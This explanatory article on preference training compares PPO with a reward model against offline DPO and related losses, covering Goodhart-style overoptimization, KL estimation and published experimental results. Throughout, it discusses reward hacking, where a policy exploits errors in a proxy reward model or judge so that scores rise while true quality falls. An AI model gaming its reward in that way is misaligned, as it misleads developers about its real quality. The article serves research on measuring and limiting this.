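# Overoptimization at equal KL: reward-model reinforcement learning compared with offline direct alignment

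## What are reward-model RL and direct alignment, and what is overoptimization?

A large language model acquires its general abilities by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Developers then train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes next. People, or another model standing in for them, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model toward responses people prefer.

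Two families of methods do this. Reward-model reinforcement learning (reward-model RL) trains a second model to score responses, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct alignment fits the language model directly to the marked pairs, without a scoring model. Both start from the supervised fine-tuned model, which serves as the *reference policy*. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model viewed as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x.

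### One preference pair, two pipelines

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026), a tutorial on these methods, illustrates preference data with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. A labeler prefers the polite one, and this comparison is stored as a triple (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing response.

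In reward-model RL this triple helps to train a reward model r(x, y), a network that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, which comes from statistical work of 1952 on paired comparisons, connects such numbers to choices:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) averaged over the dataset, so the polite answer's score rises relative to the curt one's. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt does not change them. The derivation of direct alignment depends on this property.

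The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the policy on a KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the trained policy itself produces. It is zero when the trained policy matches the reference policy, and it grows as the trained policy favors responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

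The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current policy writes fresh responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts the drift penalty from each score. Another network estimates the expected score at each token, and PPO raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected. It clips the update so that no single step moves the policy far, then repeats the process with new samples. The student's triple affects this stage only through the reward model, which is now scoring responses that no labeler has seen.

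Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and arrives at a loss that needs no sampling. For any reward function, the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(r/β). Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 1 the optimum favors the better one by about 2.7 to 1, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000 to 1. The term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is why the formula had been of little practical use for language models. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

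$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtract one reward from the other and Z(x) disappears. What remains goes into the reward model's own loss, with the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the optimal one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

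The student's triple now trains the language model directly. Each update raises the probability of the polite answer and lowers that of the curt one, with a larger step the more strongly the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. The earlier reward is replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref), called the *implicit reward*.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC as one loss

DPO has close relatives. Write ρ for the difference of the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplication by β. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several direct alignment methods minimize the average of g(βρ) over the dataset and differ only in the convex function g:

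- DPO uses the logistic loss, g(z) = −log σ(z).
- IPO (identity policy optimization) uses the squared loss, g(z) = (z − 1)².
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, g(z) = max(0, 1 − z).

The choice of loss matters most once the policy already ranks a pair correctly. The logistic loss keeps falling as z grows, so DPO keeps widening the gap, though with a shrinking gradient. The hinge loss is flat beyond z = 1, so training on that pair stops. The squared loss rises again beyond 1, so IPO pushes z back toward 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO because they expected DPO to drift toward policies that always give the same answer.

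The name "SLiC" refers to two different losses. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies a hinge loss to human preferences. This loss compares the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, without a reference policy. A separate term keeps the model near its starting point by maintaining the probability of a target response. The "SLiC" in the general loss is a version that adds a reference policy to the hinge loss.

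### The same optimum on paper

Both pipelines solve the same objective, and Tang and colleagues prove for the whole family of losses that the policy that globally minimizes the direct loss is also the optimal KL-regularized policy for a reward function that globally minimizes the matching reward loss. The pipelines can still end in different places because training uses a finite set of pairs and a network of limited capacity, and it stops well before any global minimum. Zeng and colleagues state that the two are not equivalent in practice, since DPO's loss can be at its minimum for policies that put probability on responses that aren't in the dataset.

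The training procedures also differ in where the responses come from. PPO trains *on-policy*, on responses sampled from the current policy, while standard DPO trains *offline*, on responses fixed before training began. In the textbook recipe, those responses are sampled from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice people prefer to reuse public preference datasets, whose responses may come from quite different models. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference policy on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between the two.

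A reward model can label as many new responses as the policy generates, but its labels can be wrong. Offline DPO uses only the original labels.

The two procedures also limit drift from the reference policy on different sets of responses. PPO penalizes KL on the policy's own samples. A direct alignment loss has no explicit KL term, so any restraint comes from the shape of g. Tang and colleagues expanded the loss for a policy still close to the reference policy and found one term that favors winning responses over losing ones and another that penalizes the square of ρ on the responses in the dataset. The gradient of the true KL has much the same form as the gradient of this squared penalty, except that it averages over the policy's own responses. An offline-trained policy can therefore drift on responses missing from the dataset without being penalized. In their summarization experiments,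 the squared penalty and the true KL moved together when β was large and diverged when it was small.

In direct alignment, β influences KL but does not fix it, and the same β restrains the policy more under the squared loss than under the logistic loss. Two runs with equal β therefore don't necessarily reach the same KL, so a comparison of methods at equal KL has to use the KL that each run actually reached.

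### Proxies, gold measures and overoptimization

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran a controlled test of it on language models. Human labels are too expensive for the thousands of measurements such a test needs, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs labeled by the large one, then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. That score first rose with KL and later fell.

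The field's terms come from this design. The *proxy* is whatever training optimizes. The *gold measure* is an independent measure of quality that stands in for true preference. Experiments on this subject use a large held-out reward or preference model, a reward function that the experimenter wrote in advance, or a strong language model as judge. None of these is human preference itself, and a policy that exploits the judge's quirks will look better than it is.

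*Overoptimization* is further optimization of the proxy that lowers the gold measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 paper, defines it almost identically, as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. The two measures can disagree without overoptimization. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting responses for high proxy reward raises true quality by only half as much as proxy reward on average, because the other half of the increase is noise. The proxy overstates the gain, but true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues analyze this case and conclude that the decline they observed must have some further cause.

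The term "overoptimization" applies less clearly to direct alignment. With a reward model, one can observe the proxy score rising while the gold score falls. DPO has no separate score to track, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, acknowledge that reward hacking (raising the proxy reward without improving true quality) is not well defined there. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, resolve this by broadening the definition of a proxy to include the preference dataset. A finite dataset is an imperfect proxy for what people want, and a policy can fit its pairs more and more closely while writing worse responses.

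Experimental results support the wider usage. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 as the judge. They did not run PPO for comparison. For all three losses, quality rose and then fell as policies moved further from the reference policy, although the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. Runs with a weak penalty on drift performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Their decline began before any pair was repeated, so memorization from repeated pairs cannot explain it.

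### Which loses more at equal KL?

Both methods overoptimize, so the question is which has lost more true quality once both have moved the same KL from the reference policy. That could mean the method with the lower gold score at a given KL, or the one that has fallen further from its own peak. These measures can disagree, since a method with a high peak and a steep decline could still have the higher gold score. KL is also a contestable measure, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare how much different algorithms have optimized.

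It isn't clear in advance which method should overoptimize more. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward-model RL relies on the reward model generalizing to responses unlike those it was trained on, and that DPO avoids this step. That counts in favor of direct alignment, since DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. But according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the same group also argued that the learned reward function regularizes the whole process, and that removing it may leave DPO under-regularized.

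The evidence is hard to interpret because comparisons often conflate the choice of algorithm, such as PPO or DPO, with the choice between online and offline training responses. A developer can also apply a direct alignment loss to fresh samples from the current policy, using a proxy model to pick the winner of each pair. This is called *online direct alignment*. Zhao and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, in which the reference policy generates the responses before training and a learned model ranks them.

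| Method | Who writes the responses | Who labels them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Current policy | Reward model | Policy gradient |
| Online direct alignment | Current policy | Reward or preference model | DPO, IPO or similar |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank variant | Reference policy, before training | Reward or ranking model | Hinge |
| Offline DPO | Reference policy or other models, before training | Original labelers | Logistic |

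The 2024 comparison of online and offline alignment by Tang and colleagues is often cited in arguments about PPO and DPO, but it tested online IPO against offline IPO instead, because PPO is on-policy by design and has no natural offline form. Using the same loss for both still leaves two differences, the source of the responses and the source of the labels. When PPO beats offline DPO, the loss, the responses, the labels, or the effort that went into tuning each method could be responsible.

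## How are two methods compared at equal KL, and is KL a fair measure?

The usual way to measure a gap between PPO and offline DPO is to train many policies, estimate each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, and plot its gold score against that KL. Gao and colleagues established this design for reward-model RL in 2022, and later comparisons of online and offline training use it.

### The gold-model experiments

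Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 policies already trained on human demonstrations of instruction following, most with 1.2 billion parameters. They labeled the response with the higher gold score as the winner in every pair, so the labels contained no noise. They varied the proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and held back 10,000 of the 100,000 pairs for validation. They then set the reference policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

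They optimized against each proxy with PPO and also with best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. In best-of-n, the reference policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, so a larger n means stronger optimization. For the test question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the selected response with n = 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

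Gao and colleagues described those curves in terms of d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance: for small changes to a policy, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the decline counteracts that rise. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data. In the PPO runs, the same value of a fit every proxy size, while b shrank as the proxy grew, so larger reward models helped mainly by delaying the decline.

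Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms). The formula then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The PPO formula has weaker support. They picked it after trying several others, and its slope is infinite at d = 0, where d is the square root of the KL, so it can't be right for very small KL. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that it also fits results from direct alignment, but a quadratic in d fits them about as well, so the fit is weak evidence about the mechanism.

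Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, but varied the penalty coefficient in a separate set of runs. A heavier penalty made the policy stop drifting sooner. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so it acted like early stopping. They caution that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. If it holds, runs with different penalties fall on the same curve of gold score against KL, and a comparison needs to account only for the KL each run reached.

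### Three meanings of "degrades more"

Two hypothetical methods show how a comparison at equal KL can go wrong. Both follow the PPO formula, with a = 1 and b = 0.4 for method A, and a = 1.2 and b = 0.6 for method B. Method B therefore gains faster at first and loses faster later. The derivative of the formula is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where d is the square root of KL, and the peak score is b times d. Method A peaks at a KL of about 20 with a score of 1.79, and method B at about 7.4 with a score of 1.63.

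| KL from the reference policy | 4 | 7.4 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score of method A | 1.45 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.54 |
| Gold score of method B | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.19 |

A study that compared the two at KL 4 would report that B is better, and a study at KL 25 would report that A is much better. Both would be correct. No single budget can rank methods whose curves cross, and "B degrades more" could mean any of these:

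- B has a lower gold score at a given KL. This is true above 7.4 nats and false below.
- B peaks earlier. This is true, and it doesn't depend on a choice of budget.
- B falls more steeply after its peak. This is also true: by KL 25 it has lost 0.46 from its peak, while A has lost 0.01.

A low score does not by itself show overoptimization. For example, a method C with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 peaks at a KL of about 55. At KL 40 it scores 1.46 and is still improving, while method A scores 1.66 but has been getting worse for 20 nats. Only A has overoptimized by that point, but it still scores higher because C is a weaker method.

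Fitting the formula also limits what a study can find. If u is the distance divided by the distance at which a method peaks, the PPO formula gives the score as a share of its peak, u(1 − log u), whatever a and b are. Any method that follows it has lost 39% of its peak gain at twice its peak distance, which is four times the peak KL. A method that peaked early and then declined unusually gently, in proportion to its gains, would not fit this formula. To detect one, a study has to show its raw measurements as well as the fitted curves. For best-of-n, the formula becomes u(2 − u), so the whole gain is lost at twice the peak distance.

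The comparison also depends on whether the developer must use the whole KL budget. At exactly 25 nats, A leads B by 0.61, which is the relevant figure if nobody notices B's decline. If the developer may use *up to* 25 nats and has a gold measure good enough to show when to stop, they would stop B at its peak, and the lead would shrink to 0.16.

### Estimating KL from samples

The KL values on the horizontal axis of these plots are also estimates. Sequence-level KL is an average over every response the trained policy could generate, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that computing it exactly is intractable. Researchers instead sample responses from the trained policy and compare the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to them.

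The simplest estimate of KL is the log ratio of the two probabilities, summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses. It is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but single values vary widely. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used this estimate to compare alignment methods on movie reviews, with 512 review openings and four completions of each.

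An estimate of KL from sampled tokens is reliable only when averaged over many samples. Suppose the trained policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.19 nats. A sample of the first token gives an estimate of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and a sample of the second gives log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Neither is close to 0.19, and the second is negative, which a true KL never is.

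Tang and colleagues reduced this noise in their comparison of online and offline IPO. They sampled one response to each of 256 training prompts, calculated the exact KL between the two models' full next-token distributions at every position, and summed over the response. In the two-token example, this gives 0.19 every time. The estimate still varies because the text leading up to each position is sampled. (The definition of KL in their paper inverts the log ratio, but the procedure they describe gives the standard quantity.)

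Replacing a sampled value with its exact average in this way is a standard statistical technique called Rao-Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models and proves that the resulting estimator is unbiased and never has higher variance than the plain log ratio.

Another common choice is the K3 estimator, s − 1 − log s, where s is the reference policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the trained policy's. It is also unbiased and never negative, and in the two-token example it gives 0.10 or 0.58. Shah and colleagues describe it as the lower-variance option that practitioners often prefer, but the experiments in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* found no meaningful reduction in variance from any alternative to the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, and some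 alternatives had unbounded variance.

The sampling error in a KL estimate depends on the number of responses. If the log ratios of whole responses had a standard deviation of 8 nats (an invented figure), their average would have a standard error of 0.5 nats over 256 responses and 1.4 nats over 32. Tang and colleagues used only 32 prompts for a larger model to save computation, though their exact per-token sums should be less noisy than averages of whole-response log ratios. An error of one nat is harmless where the curve is flat, but it could change the ranking near a point where the two methods' curves cross.

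KL values are also hard to compare across studies. Tang and colleagues measured KL on training prompts, while Ji and colleagues measured it on test prompts and sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes a model's more likely tokens even more likely. Within a study, these choices apply to every method, so they distort comparisons less.

PPO also uses a KL estimator to compute the penalty during training. An estimator that gives the right value on average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Of the four arrangements that Shah and colleagues analyzed, only subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives an unbiased gradient. Adding the same log ratio to the loss instead contributes a gradient that averages zero, so it doesn't restrain the policy. In their training runs on mathematics problems, adding it to the loss sometimes led to instability, and using K3 in the reward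 led to collapse.

The rewards in those experiments came from checking answers, so this evidence is about the penalty, not learned reward models. In training on human feedback, models trained with the Rao-Blackwellized penalty were on the reward–KL frontier more often than models trained with the plain estimator. Two groups could therefore both run "PPO with a KL penalty" and get different frontiers because they used different KL estimators.

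### Equal KL, unequal changes

Gao and colleagues based their warning about KL on a comparison of PPO with best-of-n. PPO used far more KL to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL. They attribute this to how the two methods move away from the reference policy. Best-of-n always samples from the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the policy the last step produced, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

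For that comparison, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, as was common at the time, rather than estimating it from samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples, as with long free-form answers. Any error overstates the KL of best-of-n, so correcting it would make PPO look even less efficient by comparison.

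The general reason is that KL counts every change to the policy, whether or not the change affects quality. A new habit of phrasing can increase KL without affecting the score from either the proxy or the gold model. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding very little KL.

Wasted KL can look like overoptimization. Suppose three quarters of the KL in a copy of method A comes from irrelevant changes. At KL 20, the copy has made only 5 nats' worth of useful change, so it scores 1.52 where A scores 1.79, even though it has exploited the proxy no more than A has. Its peak is just as high as A's but comes at KL 80 instead of KL 20. Offline DPO may waste KL in this way, since its loss does not penalize drift on responses missing from the dataset. If waste alone explained a low DPO curve, the curve would be stretched to the right with its peak at the same height,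 so a lower peak would need another explanation.

KL adds up over the tokens of a response. A policy that differs from the reference policy by 0.1 nats per token has a KL of 5 nats over 50 tokens and 10 over 100. If one method teaches a model to write longer answers, its KL is higher for the same change per token. In direct alignment experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length in the training objective shifted the frontier of win rate against KL, but did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse. They also found that smaller models, and models with a tighter KL budget, relied more on length as a cue for quality.

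Dividing KL by the number of tokens can understate how much a policy has changed. A policy that has learned to refuse a request may differ from the reference policy only in its first few words, then continue as the reference policy would after the same opening. The longer the refusal, the smaller this change is per token. Reporting response length alongside total KL is more informative than reporting either total or per-token KL alone.

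The usual KL, reverse KL or KL(policy ‖ reference), averages over the trained policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), averages over the reference policy's responses. Two policies with equal reverse KL can have very different forward KL. Suppose the reference policy gives answers X and Y 49.5% of the time each, and answer Z 1% of the time. One trained policy always gives X. Another gives Z 28% of the time and splits the rest evenly between X and Y. Both have a reverse KL of 0.70 nats. The forward KL is infinite for the policy that always gives X, because it never produces Y or Z, and 0.28 nats for the other.

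These two policies have the same KL from the reference policy, but they have changed in very different ways. The policy that always gives X has lost variety, but X was already a common answer under the reference policy. The other policy gives Z, a rare answer, 28 times as often as the reference policy does. If the proxy overrates Z, perhaps because its training data contained few such answers, the error harms only the second policy.

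Ji and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect PPO and DPO to differ in this way. They consider divergence between the trained policy and the *optimal* policy, and show that reinforcement learning minimizes KL(trained ‖ optimal) while a general form of DPO minimizes KL(optimal ‖ trained). A sufficiently flexible model would reach the optimal policy with either method. A less flexible model trained by RL should concentrate on the optimal policy's main peak, while one trained by DPO should spread out to cover all of the peaks and put probability on poor responses between them.

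On one movie-review prompt, the DPO policy did give too much probability to responses that the reference policy rarely generates. The proof assumes many responses per prompt, all sampled from the reference policy, so it applies only loosely to DPO trained on an existing dataset with two responses per prompt.

Two methods trained with the same β can still reach different KLs, so KL has to be measured. Ji and colleagues point out that in PPO, β scales a penalty on the reward, while in DPO it scales the policy's log ratio inside the loss. The KL of an unfinished run also depends on how long it has trained.

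### The case for KL

These objections apply to KL as a measure of how hard a method has optimized, but KL also measures how far a policy has drifted from the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues note that a policy with a small KL largely keeps the reference policy's abilities, which is why researchers usually judge alignment methods by the reward they achieve for a given drift. For a developer who wants to limit drift, wasted KL is a real defect of a method, and it makes no difference whether a low score comes from waste or from exploiting the proxy.

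KL can be computed for every method, even for a DPO policy that never had a reward model, because it requires only the probabilities of the trained policy and the reference policy. Tang and colleagues chose it because it measures drift in the same way across algorithms and hyperparameters. Reverse KL is the more relevant direction because, if the proxy's training data came from the reference policy, the responses that raise reverse KL most are those the proxy scores least reliably.

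There is a mathematical argument too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* includes a proof that KL limits how much any method can gain. Let σ be the standard deviation of gold reward among the reference policy's responses, and assume the rewards are normally distributed. For a policy with KL of at most K and any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

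Minimizing the right side over t shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K), which is two standard deviations at two nats and four at eight. This bound doesn't depend on the training algorithm. The same steps applied to the negative of the reward limit any loss of reward to σ√(2K). In this idealized setting, KL is a fair measure because two methods at equal KL have the same limits on how much they can raise or lower the reward.

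The same work shows that the amount of preference data also limits the possible gain. With M comparisons, that gain grows only with √(log M), so the useful KL budget grows with log M, and KL beyond that budget mostly adds risk. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles log M. Gao and colleagues had found the same tendency in experiments, where more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A comparison at equal KL is therefore fair only if both methods learned from the same amount of preference data.

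Fresh labels also matter. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a distance d into k equal stages, and training a new reward model before each, would raise the final score by b·d·log k if a and b stayed constant and the distances added up. They did not test this, but the calculation suggests that a method with updated labels could look much more resistant to overoptimization at the same KL for reasons unrelated to its loss.

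### Matching on proxy reward, compute or peak score

Proxy reward seems a natural alternative to KL, since training increases it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike than they had against KL. PPO began with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

Comparing methods at equal proxy score is hard to extend to offline DPO. One could score a DPO policy's responses with the reward model that PPO used, but DPO never optimized that score. PPO would reach any given score partly by exploiting the reward model's errors, which DPO had no opportunity to do, so the design of the comparison would favor DPO. Using DPO's implicit reward instead would be no better, because its scale depends on β and on the policy itself.

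Matching compute shows which method does better on a given compute budget. Online training has to generate responses and train an extra model, so at equal compute an offline method can take more training steps. Tang and colleagues acknowledged this difference and chose not to match compute. Matching compute is a problem for studying overoptimization because it may stop one method well before its peak and the other far past it. The comparison would then mostly reflect when each run stopped.

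Comparing peak scores leaves KL out of the comparison, so wasted KL doesn't affect the result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* compares the highest gold score reached at any level of optimization. Peak scores followed the same √(log M) pattern under best-of-n and an idealized form of KL-regularized RL that reweights samples from the reference policy. Neither method involved training a policy, so the result doesn't show that the pattern would be the same for PPO and DPO.

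A peak score doesn't show how much quality falls past the peak, which matters when the developer has no gold measure and can't tell where the peak is. It also favors the method with more runs and checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and the measured score of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest measured score will be about 0.15 too high on average, and with a hundred checkpoints it will be about 0.25 too high. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another.

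## What happened when PPO and offline DPO were measured against the same reference policy?

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO and, in the same paper, made the first comparison of its frontier with PPO's. They chose a task with a known reward function so they could measure true quality without a judge. Later experiments used human preference data, which is closer to practice but makes quality harder to measure.

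### Positive movie reviews with a known reward

The task was to continue a movie review so that it sounded positive. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a real review, and the reference policy was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on movie reviews. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions from the reference policy for each of 25,000 prompts and used the classifier to label all six pairs of completions per prompt. This gave 150,000 comparisons without labeling errors.

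DPO trained on these pairs. PPO optimized a reward model trained on the same pairs and, in separate runs, optimized the classifier's score directly. PPO's target KL ranged from 3 to 12 nats, and DPO's β ranged from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured each policy's average true reward and KL on test prompts.

DPO earned the highest reward at every KL, beating even the PPO runs that optimized the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO's trade-off between reward and KL "strictly dominates PPO".

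Overoptimization can't explain why those last PPO runs lost, because a policy trained on the true reward has no proxy errors to exploit. Their shortfall must come from PPO's optimization. For any reward function, the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective has the highest average reward possible at its KL. A policy with the same KL and a higher average reward would score higher on the objective than its maximizer, which is impossible. PPO with the true reward optimizes this objective directly. DPO was trained only on which completion in each pair was more positive, yet it reached a higher reward at the same KL. PPO must therefore have made changes that increased KL but did little for sentiment.

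Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO may be inefficient because it has to learn the expected scores against which it judges responses, and poor estimates make its updates noisy. In a related result, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes PPO's updates, even though every preference between responses stays the same. The constant doesn't change DPO's updates, which depend only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Neither group isolated how much this contributes to PPO's inefficiency.

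The sentiment experiment is weak evidence about overoptimization because Rafailov and colleagues report no decline in true reward for any method as KL grew. The frontier therefore shows how much reward each method achieves at a given KL, but not which method degrades more.

The design also made a decline unlikely. The preference data was plentiful, free of noise, and drawn from the reference policy, which is the best case for offline DPO. The gold measure was narrow, since a completion that repeated praise without making sense could still get a high sentiment score, so a loss of fluency could have gone undetected.

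The same paper compares the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference pairs labeled by people. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which neither policy was trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. These results don't include KL values, so one policy may have drifted much further from the reference policy than the other.

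In a third task, dialogue, the DPO model's win rate dipped slightly as training continued. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was overoptimization but left the question open. They had no PPO run of their own for comparison, and they found no prompt or sampling temperature with which the public PPO model they tried outperformed the base model.

### Reddit summaries with KL reported for both methods

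*REBEL* (2024) proposes a reinforcement learning method of the same name and uses PPO and offline DPO as baselines. The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the same Reddit summarization dataset, TL;DR. DPO trained on about 93,000 human-labeled pairs. PPO optimized against a reward model trained on preference data from the same source, generating summaries for prompts from a companion set of about 117,000 posts.

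The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one on 600 test posts, and they averaged the results over three random seeds. Their "iterative DPO" is a form of online direct alignment.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Reference policy | 24.9% | −0.51 | 0 |
| 1.4 billion | Offline DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 |
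| 1.4 billion | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4 billion | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| 2.8 billion | Reference policy | 28.2% | −0.38 | 0 |
| 2.8 billion | Offline DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| 2.8 billion | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| 2.8 billion | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |

The smaller models allow a comparison at nearly equal KL, but only by coincidence. The researchers ran each method at a single setting, with 0.05 as both PPO's penalty coefficient and DPO's β, and the two policies finished within 0.3 nats of each other. PPO's win rate was 9 points higher, and the standard deviation across seeds was below 2 points for both methods. Relative to the reference policy, DPO's win rate rose about two thirds as much as PPO's.

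This is a lower gold score at a given KL, which is only one possible meaning of "degrades more". A single point doesn't show whether a policy is still improving or already past its peak. At this size, DPO's reward-model score is also far below PPO's. DPO may have moved away from the reference policy in ways that affected neither score, or it may have fit the preference pairs too closely, which could have lowered both. DPO never trained against that reward model, so its low score there doesn't show which happened.

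For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, *REBEL* reports a KL of 64.3 nats for DPO and 27.2 for PPO, but almost the same reward-model score for both. A comparison at equal proxy score should favor DPO, but GPT-4 still gave PPO's summaries a win rate almost 14 points higher. DPO clearly did worse here, but this result doesn't show how it would have done if it had stopped at 27 nats.

At 6.9 billion parameters, PPO's win rate was 77.6% and DPO's was 68.4%. The researchers took the PPO figure from an earlier study and reported no KL at this size.

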